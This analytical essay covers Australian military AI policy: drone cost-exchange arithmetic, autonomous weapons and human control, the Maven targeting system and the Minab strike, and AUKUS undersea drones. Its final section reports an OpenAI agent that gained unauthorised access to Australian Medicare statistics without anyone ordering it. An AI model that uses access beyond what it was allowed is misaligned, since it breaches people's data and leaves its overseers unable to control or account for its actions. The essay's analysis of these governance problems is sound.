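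Ryan thinks AI could help militaries learn faster. A Ukrainian non-profit system called OCHI collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews and has gathered two million hours of footage since 2022. Developers use it to train models that recognise targets, compare tactics and assess which weapons work. Ryan also cites the American targeting system Maven, which went through more than 50 rounds of improvement in its first ten months of supporting Ukraine.

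According to Ryan, AI guidance has raised the strike success of Ukraine's small attack drones from 30–50 per cent to 80 per cent. A unit that once needed two or three drones per hit would now need an average of about 1.25. The figure measures how well software steers a drone, though Ryan presents it as a benefit of the learning system. The footage may well have helped developers build the guidance, but he doesn't show how much of the gain came from the footage. He also gives no comparable figure for tactics or doctrine, which he wants the ADF to use AI to improve.

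His five recommendations for Australia are:

1. Politicians should push the military to learn. The ADF would have to report to the government every year on how war is changing, and ministers would take part in war games.
2. The ADF should check whether its promotion system holds back officers who experiment, and its chiefs should state publicly which kinds of failure they will accept.
3. The ADF should use AI to find lessons in the mass of public, allied and secret reporting on current wars, and leave the decisions to people.
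4. Each service and its reserves should have drone and counter-drone units with large numbers of cheap systems, many of them made in Australia.
5. Defence should set up emergency purchasing that accepts more technical risk in return for speed, with an intermediary like Ukraine's Brave1 to connect soldiers, companies and officials.

The annual report would be cheap and quick to introduce, and the US Congress already requires a similar one. The purchasing reform probably matters most, because learning lessons faster helps little if equipment still takes ten years to arrive.

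### The price of stopping a drone

Much of Ryan's case rests on the cost exchange, which compares the cost of stopping a weapon with the cost of the weapon. The Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone, costs Russia as little as US$35,000. By late 2024, Ukraine had interceptor drones costing US$1,000 to US$5,000 that could stop about 70 per cent of incoming Shaheds. At that rate, if Ukraine sends one US$5,000 interceptor at each Shahed, it spends about US$7,100 for each one it stops.

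| Weapon | Price (US$) | Assumed success | Cost per Shahed stopped (US$) | Compared with a US$35,000 Shahed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor drone | 5,000 | 70% | about 7,100 | one-fifth |
| Interceptor drone | 5,000 | 90% | about 5,600 | one-sixth |
| NASAMS missile | just over 1 million | 100% | just over 1 million | about 29 times |
| Patriot missile | over 3 million | 100% | over 3 million | at least 86 times |

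The prices and the two interceptor success rates are Ryan's. The calculation assumes that missiles never miss, which understates their cost per drone stopped. It may also understate the interceptors' cost, because Ryan's 70 per cent is the share of Shaheds defeated and he doesn't say how many interceptors each one took. Even so, Ukraine could send almost five US$5,000 interceptors at every Shahed and still spend less per drone stopped than Russia paid for it.

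The figures leave out radars, crews and training, as well as the value of what the drone would have hit. A Patriot fired at a Shahed heading for a power station may be worth the money, but the defender may then have no Patriot left for a ballistic missile, which a small interceptor drone can't stop.

The exchange can also change within months. Ryan put the interception rate above 90 per cent in March 2026. After visiting Kyiv that autumn, Ryan (2026), in *Return to Ukraine*, reported that Russia was sending nearly 300 Shaheds a day and that many interceptors were too slow for the jet-powered Geran-4. Ukrainian military aircraft were filling the gap, and people in Kyiv felt the shortage of Patriots most. By the arithmetic above, a US$5,000 interceptor pays for itself against a US$35,000 drone if it succeeds one time in seven, but its low price doesn't help if it is too slow to catch the drone.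 If Australia had bought a large stock of interceptors in 2024, many might be obsolete by now. This supports Ryan's call for faster purchasing more than it supports any particular product.

### From Ukraine to the Pacific

Lessons from Ukraine may not apply to the Pacific. Ukraine is fighting mainly on land, along a front of about 1,200 kilometres, while the flight from Hawaii to Guam alone is about 6,400 kilometres. Ryan addresses this problem in the Australian Army Research Centre's *Translating Ukraine Lessons for the Pacific Theatre* by testing each lesson against four differences between the regions: distance; terrain, vegetation and weather; politics and culture; and the abilities of the likely enemy.

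He accepts that distance changes a good deal. Armies could fill the Taiwan Strait with drones, but long stretches of the Pacific would have few. A larger share of the drones would need long range, which makes them more expensive. Larger craft could carry short-range drones close to their targets, as Ukraine has done in the Black Sea and with an aircraft that released strike drones inside Russia. Sharing lessons would also be harder, because an enemy would try to cut communications between widely scattered forces. That is a problem for any Pacific version of OCHI, which depends on a steady flow of video.

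Counter-drone defences would have to cover bases and supply routes across the region, and Ryan expects this to take hundreds or possibly thousands of units. If Australia and its allies put 20 interceptors at each of 1,000 sites, at US$5,000 per interceptor, the interceptors would cost US$100 million, about the price of 33 Patriot missiles. The crews and radars would probably cost far more, and many of the sites might never come under attack, so the cost per drone stopped is a poor guide to the cost of defending the Pacific.

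Ryan replies that short-range drones will still matter wherever troops land. In *We Need to Do Better*, an article for The Interpreter, Ryan (2026) describes an exercise in Germany in April and May 2026 in which a smaller Ukrainian team repeatedly destroyed an American armoured brigade. The organisers had to bring "dead" vehicles back to keep the exercise going. Ryan thinks an Australian force would do no better, and that on Pacific islands it would face a denser network of Chinese sensors and weapons. He is probably right that the Australian Army is unprepared, since it has few drones and little equipment to detect or stop them. But the Ukrainians found the American vehicles by the dust they raised. Natural forest covers 88 per cent of Papua New Guinea, according to Ryan's earlier paper, so finding vehicles there could be much harder.

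*Fast following*, an article in the Lowy Institute's *Interpreter*, notes that Ukraine's uncrewed boats have put about a third of Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of action and forced the fleet to leave its base at Sevastopol. The article recommends copying other countries' successful ideas quickly, but warns against copying a tactic without the conditions that made it work. In the Black Sea, one such condition was that Russian ships were within reach of boats launched from Ukraine's own coast, and few of Australia's likely targets would be so close.

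Distance protects Australia least against drones launched from inside the country. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with small drones it had smuggled deep into Russia in civilian trucks. Ryan argues that China could do the same to Australian bases with drones from shopping centres and explosives stolen from mines. Cheap interceptors would help against such an attack but not against the ballistic missiles that Roggeveen and Vallance describe, so northern bases need defences against both.

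The government says its 2026 strategy accounts for this. C-UAS Hub's *Australia to invest up to 3.6 billion in drones and counter-UAS capabilities* reports that Marles cited the Middle East when he said "you need counter-drone technology as well". In The Strategist's *NDS 2026*, an ASPI analyst welcomed the counter-drone spending as protection for northern bases and forces sent overseas. Ryan says the 2026 strategy partly makes up for the 2024 one, which in his view largely ignored the war in Ukraine.

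Ryan's remaining complaint is that Defence still prefers a few complex machines to many cheap ones. The Perth USAsia Centre's *The 2026 National Defence Strategy* also expects spending on uncrewed systems to keep favouring small numbers of high-value systems. In the budget figures that Open Forum reported, smaller systems get only about a fifth of the money for uncrewed systems. But Ryan's own work on the Pacific partly supports the government's approach. If distance calls for more long-range drones, buying Ghost Sharks is a reasonable response to Australia's geography. Having so few small drones and interceptors for the Army is much harder to justify.

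### Do submarines crowd out drones?

Ryan blames part of the shortage on AUKUS. After the Spiderweb attack, he wrote in The Sydney Morning Herald (*Ukrainian drone strikes show up Australia's out-of-date defences*) that the nuclear-powered submarines are leaving the rest of the ADF short of money and will arrive too late to deter China. He wants a mix of crewed and uncrewed equipment, some of it expensive and some cheap.

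Chris Barrie, a former chief of the ADF, goes further and wants Australia to scrap the submarines. The Lowy Institute's *AUKUS*, an Interpreter article from November 2026, compares such doubts with those of two Australian officers in the 1930s, when Australia was relying on a British fleet at Singapore. Richard Williams, the first head of Australia's air force, wanted long-range aircraft to guard the sea approaches instead, and the army's John Lavarack warned that the fleet might never come. Both men lost their posts. The comparison is a fair warning against letting an ally's priorities decide what Australia buys. It is less persuasive as a case against the submarines, since they would be long-range weapons under Australian command that could guard the sea approaches, much as Williams wanted.

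In their ASPI explainer, John Blaxland and Kate Rosengreen argue for nuclear-powered submarines partly because AI makes diesel-electric ones easier to detect. A diesel-electric submarine must regularly raise a mast to take in air while it recharges its batteries, a dozen times or more between Perth and Darwin. Satellites and drones can spot the mast's wake, and AI can flag it as an anomaly and compare it with decades of records of submarine movements. A nuclear-powered submarine can stay down for the whole journey. Better sensors might eventually find it too, but Blaxland and Rosengreen argue that the deep ocean is noisy and vast, and that an enemy's sensors would be early targets in a war. China evidently still considers nuclear-powered submarines worth building.

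They also have a partial answer on timing. American Virginia-class submarines operate from a base near Perth under AUKUS, although the United States decides how to use them. They divide the programme's A$368 billion cost over 30 years to get A$12.3 billion a year, which is about a fifth of current defence spending and eight to ten times the average yearly budget for uncrewed systems. Actual spending will be uneven, so it could put much more pressure on other programmes' budgets in some years than in others.

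The crowding-out argument is weakest for the cheapest equipment. One per cent of the submarines' average yearly cost would buy well over 10,000 interceptors at Ryan's top price. Australia could afford these without cancelling anything, and Ryan says in his Analysis that the failure to learn is "not a resource problem". But long-range drones, radars and the people to run hundreds of counter-drone units cost enough to compete with the submarines for money, and Australia needs more of them because of the Pacific's distances.

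## Human control of autonomous weapons and the effect on deterrence

If Australia buys many more drones, it will also have to decide what they may do without a person's approval. Ngô Di Lân, a researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam, describes three levels of lethal autonomy in the Lowy Institute's *Time for an ASEAN agreement on lethal AI*, an Interpreter article from 2025:

- A person must approve each strike.
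- The machine makes the targeting decisions, but a person can still abort.
- The machine selects and strikes targets without meaningful human input.

A weapon that needs less supervision can react faster and operate for longer. It is also more likely to hit the wrong target, and it gives commanders fewer chances to stop a clash.

Weapons at the second and third levels are autonomous weapons, because they can strike if the operator does nothing. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* notes that about 40 militaries have used such weapons since the early 1980s. One is the Phalanx, a ship's gun. When too many missiles are approaching to handle by hand, its operator can switch on an algorithm, which immediately moves the gun to a different level.

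Human operators may not use their power to abort. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people aboard. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

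### Could Southeast Asia agree on limits?

Ngô wrote after border fighting between Cambodia and Thailand, which ended when the two countries' leaders met and agreed on a ceasefire. If both sides had used ground robots and drones that circle until they find a target, only seconds could have passed between detection and explosion. Ngô also expects Southeast Asian militaries to import most of their autonomous weapons, along with software that reflects the supplier's ideas about when to shoot.

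The proposed remedy is a limited treaty among the members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), modelled on the region's nuclear-weapon-free zone:

- Members would ban systems that select and strike human targets without further oversight, and would require a human veto over any lethal action.
- They would notify one another of tests and set up a hotline for incidents.
- They would suspend the riskiest deployments for at least three to five years while they wrote doctrine and laws.
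- The treaty would take effect after a set number of ratifications, so willing states could start without the others.

The veto is the hardest part to define and to check. If it means only that a person can abort, the treaty would allow weapons like the one that shot down the British aircraft. Requiring a person to approve each strike would offer more protection but slow the weapon down. Either kind of veto may depend on a software setting that an operator can change after the inspectors leave. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that a system's level of autonomy is "not directly observable".

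The test notifications and the hotline would be easier to introduce because they don't require anyone to inspect software. A hotline might be too slow to prevent the first shot, but it could help two governments avoid further fire.

The treaty would not bind outside powers. ASEAN would only invite them to respect the treaty's rules. ASEAN's nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty opened for signature in 1995, and a quarter of a century later none of the five recognised nuclear powers had signed the protocol meant for them. China could likewise decline the invitation, although its ships are involved in many of the South China Sea encounters that worry Ngô. The agreement would therefore be more useful between neighbours such as Cambodia and Thailand, provided both joined.

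In *Southeast Asia Can't Afford to Sit Out the "Killer Robots" Debate*, Liu (2025) found that the positions of Southeast Asian states on autonomous weapons remained unclear. An article on Fulcrum, a Singapore commentary site, also calls for ASEAN to discuss binding rules for military AI but predicts that they will be far harder to agree on than voluntary guidance.

Global talks have stalled as well. In November 2026 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged them to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control. According to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, 98 states backed binding rules. But the convention works by consensus, and *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler 2026)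 reports that the parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a ban. Ngô's ratification threshold would avoid such a deadlock, though the states that object most would stay out.

### A blockade that fires automatically

Some strategists think that removing human control could make a threat more effective. Ved Shinde, an incoming doctoral candidate at Cambridge, discusses the idea in *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, a September 2026 essay in the Lowy Institute's Interpreter. Shinde uses a thought experiment from Horowitz about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the US Navy blockaded Cuba to stop Soviet weapons from arriving. In the thought experiment, the American ships are programmed to fire at any Soviet ship that crosses the blockade line.

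The case that this would deter Moscow has three steps:

1. With ordinary ships, an American must order the attack, knowing that it could start a nuclear war. Moscow might bet that no American would give the order.
2. With automated ships, Washington makes the decision in advance and can't easily take it back.
3. If Moscow knows this, it has the last chance to avoid a fight, and a Soviet captain who crosses the line is choosing one.

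The third step depends on Moscow believing that the American ships are automated. Suppose Moscow will turn back only if it thinks the chance of American fire is above 50 per cent. It puts that chance at 20 per cent if people control the guns and 100 per cent if machines do. If Moscow believes with probability *q* that the automation is real, it estimates the chance of fire as *q* + 0.2(1 − *q*), which exceeds 50 per cent when *q* is above 37.5 per cent. Washington would therefore not need to convince Moscow completely. But if Moscow put *q* at only 25 per cent, it would estimate a 40 per cent chance of fire and send its ships. If the automation were real, the American ships would then fire and start a war that neither government wanted.

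Persuasion is difficult because an automated warship can look just like one under human control. Washington could show Moscow the software, but that might reveal how to defeat it, and Washington could change the software afterwards. The Horowitz article that Shinde links supports this objection with its point that autonomy is invisible, though it does not contain the blockade scenario.

The ships might also fire by mistake. If the software wrongly judged one ship in 200 to be breaking the blockade, and 100 ships passed nearby, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be about 39 per cent. Even when the software correctly identified a ship breaking the blockade, it might be better not to fire. In the real crisis, President Kennedy let the Soviet tanker *Bucharest* through. Programmers could have written an exception for tankers only if they had thought of it beforehand.

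In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked British members of parliament and two samples of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening NATO. All three studies produced some evidence that automated nuclear threats were more credible or effective than those under human control, but the results were inconsistent. The public, though not the politicians, also thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely. These are survey answers about nuclear threats, so they give only modest support to the blockade argument.

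A government could automate signals of its resolve, which is less dangerous than automating the decision to fire. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) discusses algorithms that would assess a state's resolve and take costly actions to signal it, and it cites existing military alert levels as a building block. An opponent can often see that forces have gone on alert, even if it can't see the algorithm, and the government can stand them down.

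Governments usually avoid limiting their own choices in this way. Horowitz expects the temptation to be strongest for nuclear states that doubt they could retaliate after an attack, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan. Australia has much less reason to do so, because its strategy of denial depends on making an attack likely to fail, and few opponents would doubt that it would shoot at forces attacking it. Autonomy might keep Australian weapons working when communications fail, but it would add little to the credibility of the threat to use them.

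### Maven and the school in Minab

Shinde's essay argues that machines lack the ability to imagine an opponent's point of view. Surprisingly, it also credits the US military's Maven system with making targeting decisions ten times faster without any loss of analytical judgement. Maven, which the American company Palantir helps run, combines battlefield data and helps identify targets.

The war between the United States, Israel and Iran that began in February 2026 gives reason to doubt that claim. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that Maven had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike during the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. US officials quoted in the press blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault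 (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If 50 teams had shared the work, each would have had about 72 minutes per target. The actual time per target could have been much longer, because planners choose many targets before a war starts. But a target chosen months earlier needs another check before the strike, because the use of a building can change. If the officials are right about outdated intelligence, the failure was probably in that check.

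Palantir's denial could be true even if Maven contributed to the deaths, because the software might have worked as designed and passed on old information that people then approved too quickly. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. By his account, Maven belongs at Ngô's first level, supposedly the safest, where a person approves each strike.

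Human planners have bombed the wrong buildings without AI, and the Minab case does not prove that AI caused the error there. But Shinde would need to compare error rates with and without Maven to support the essay's claim, and the essay does not do this.

### Australia's rules and its position at the UN

Australian commanders may soon have to act on similar recommendations. The Defence AI policy of March 2026 requires military AI to be lawful, follow a set of ethical principles, and have controls proportionate to its risks. The requirement to be lawful includes legal reviews under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Under that article, Australia must determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon or method of warfare in some or all circumstances before using it.

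An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, calls this the right policy but argues that it doesn't tell commanders how to apply it. In its example, an ally's AI recommends a target with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to give advice. Even if the scores are accurate, about three in every 50 such recommendations would be wrong, and the score doesn't show which three.

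Australia's published doctrine also lacks a settled standard for the commander's decision. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Britain's refers to "appropriate human oversight". In practice, Australian commanders work to whichever standard the ally has built into the tool. The Cove suggests drills that units could try in the meantime, such as having a second officer approve the riskier strikes and having the legal officer ask whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI.

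At the UN, Australia has taken similar positions to its AUKUS partners. It was not among the 42 states that called for meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025, and it has sponsored working papers with the United States and Britain. The government has argued that existing international law applies to autonomous weapons and that a ban would be premature. In a 2019 paper for the Geneva talks, it described human control as building up over a weapon's life, from design and testing through training and rules of engagement to reviews after use.

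The 2003 shooting is a good argument for this approach because it shows how weak a last-minute veto can be, and better testing might have prevented the error before it reached an operator. But a government could also use the earlier controls to excuse a cursory check at the end. Assaad, Dorsey and Renic, who edited a special issue of the Australian Army Journal on military AI, ask whether operators can remain more than "morally inert actioning devices" on a battlefield full of sensors and data.

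Controls early in a weapon's life also work only if the weapon doesn't change later. If an AI system received a new model every six months for five years and Defence reviewed it only at purchase, nine of its ten versions would enter service without a legal review. The Cove therefore calls for updates to trigger a new review, at least for AI that advises on targets. These reviews would take time, so Defence would probably need a quick test to separate minor updates from changes that affect how the system identifies people or objects.

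Aina Turillazzi, a doctoral candidate at the Australian National University, thinks Defence is adopting AI faster than it is writing rules for its use. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces*, Turillazzi (2026) proposes a "slow mode" for crises, in which the software would require stronger evidence and display its uncertainty. Under the proposal, Defence would also record the model version and assumptions behind important recommendations. A slow mode might have helped in a case like Minab if it had made someone check how old the intelligence was. But it would be dangerous during a missile attack, so commanders would need to know when to turn it off.

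Article 36 is about reviewing weapons, but Turillazzi's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (The Strategist, 2026) treats it as the source of a duty to use informed human judgement in targeting. A commander's duties in an attack come from the rules on distinguishing civilians from fighters, avoiding disproportionate harm and taking precautions. A weapon can pass its review and still be used unlawfully, so Australia needs the operational standard that The Cove finds missing.

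### Armed drones under the sea

Any rule about human control is hard to apply to undersea drones, because an operator can't approve or abort a strike while the drone is submerged and out of contact. AUKUS's signature project will supply payloads for these drones from 2027, and some of the payloads could be weapons.

Planners could forbid the vehicle to attack until it regains contact, but rising to communicate takes time and may reveal its position. Alternatively, they could authorise it in advance to attack a certain type of vessel in a certain area. A person would then have made a decision, but perhaps days before the strike, and the two sides might have agreed to a ceasefire in the meantime. Software would judge whether a particular vessel fitted the description. Ngô's proposed ban covers weapons that select human targets, and it is unclear whether a submarine with a hundred people aboard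 would count as a human target.

Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at Cambridge University, wants the partners to settle such questions before the payloads enter service. In *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he proposes a common protocol on when vehicles may operate without direct oversight, and an Australian doctrine that defines where a human must intervene. He also wants tests with poor communications and ambiguous contacts. Such tests would be valuable because the three countries certify software differently and vehicles trained on different data may react differently to the same sound.

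Even an unarmed vehicle could worry China. Turillazzi describes a Chinese commander who detects Ghost Sharks and Australian undersea sensors during a crisis. The commander can't easily tell whether they are defending Australia's approaches or tracking the submarines that carry China's nuclear missiles. China relies on those submarines to retaliate if an enemy destroys its land-based missiles, so a threat to them might push Beijing to act early.

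Horowitz doubts that drones will make the oceans transparent enough to track nuclear-armed submarines. Small drones have limited power and struggle to communicate, and tracking the submarines would take a huge number of sensors. The real danger to China's submarines is probably small for now. But a commander under pressure might assume the worst, and Australia plans to spend A$5.6–8.3 billion on an undersea surveillance system by 2040.

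To reduce these fears, Turillazzi wants Australia to announce which decisions it will never automate. The United States and China made a similar commitment in 2024, when they agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. An Australian promise would be easy to make, but China couldn't verify that a person controls a Ghost Shark's weapons, just as Moscow couldn't have verified that nobody controlled the ships in the automated blockade. The promise also wouldn't address the fear about tracking, since a vehicle can follow a submarine whether or not a human controls its weapons.

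Horowitz suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on naval incidents. Governments would share information about the systems they deploy and explain accidents quickly. Australia would be very unlikely to reveal where its undersea drones are, because they depend on stealth, but it could agree to report a collision or a lost vehicle through a set channel. Horowitz thinks the 1972 agreement reduced the risk of conflict only slightly and expects a new one to work best in peacetime.

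### An intrusion that nobody ordered

The second hard case was an intrusion that involved no weapon. On 18 June 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gained unauthorised access to statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Cory Alpert, a doctoral researcher at the University of Melbourne and former Biden White House official, argues in *Hostile acts without intent*, an article in the Lowy Institute's Interpreter, that nobody decided on the intrusion. There is no suggestion that Washington ordered it, and OpenAI does not appear to have ordered it either.

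Alpert writes that if a Russian or Chinese organisation had been responsible, Australia would have assumed the intrusion was a deliberate political choice. Governments can no longer assume that, or that technology from an ally is safe. Australia had weeks to investigate this intrusion, but in a military crisis it might have minutes. Alpert also cites a report that the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in September because an AI-generated assessment wrongly indicated that it was carrying nuclear weapon components. Officials checked the intelligence and found the error in time.

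"Hostile" is a misleading word for the Medicare intrusion, because hostility normally implies a purpose. People made several decisions that led to it, even if none of them chose the target. OpenAI built the agent, and someone gave it a task and internet access. A court or regulator could hold the company responsible for poor safeguards without finding that it meant harm.

Australia can't prevent another intrusion by threatening retaliation if nobody decides to carry it out, because such threats work by changing someone's decision. Fines or liability could still persuade companies to test their agents better and restrict what those agents can access. Australia would also have to be careful about accepting an accident as an excuse, since a government that had ordered a cyberattack could blame a malfunctioning agent. To establish whether an attack was ordered, investigators would need the agent's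 instructions and activity logs. A friendly company might hand these over within days, but a hostile government probably never would.
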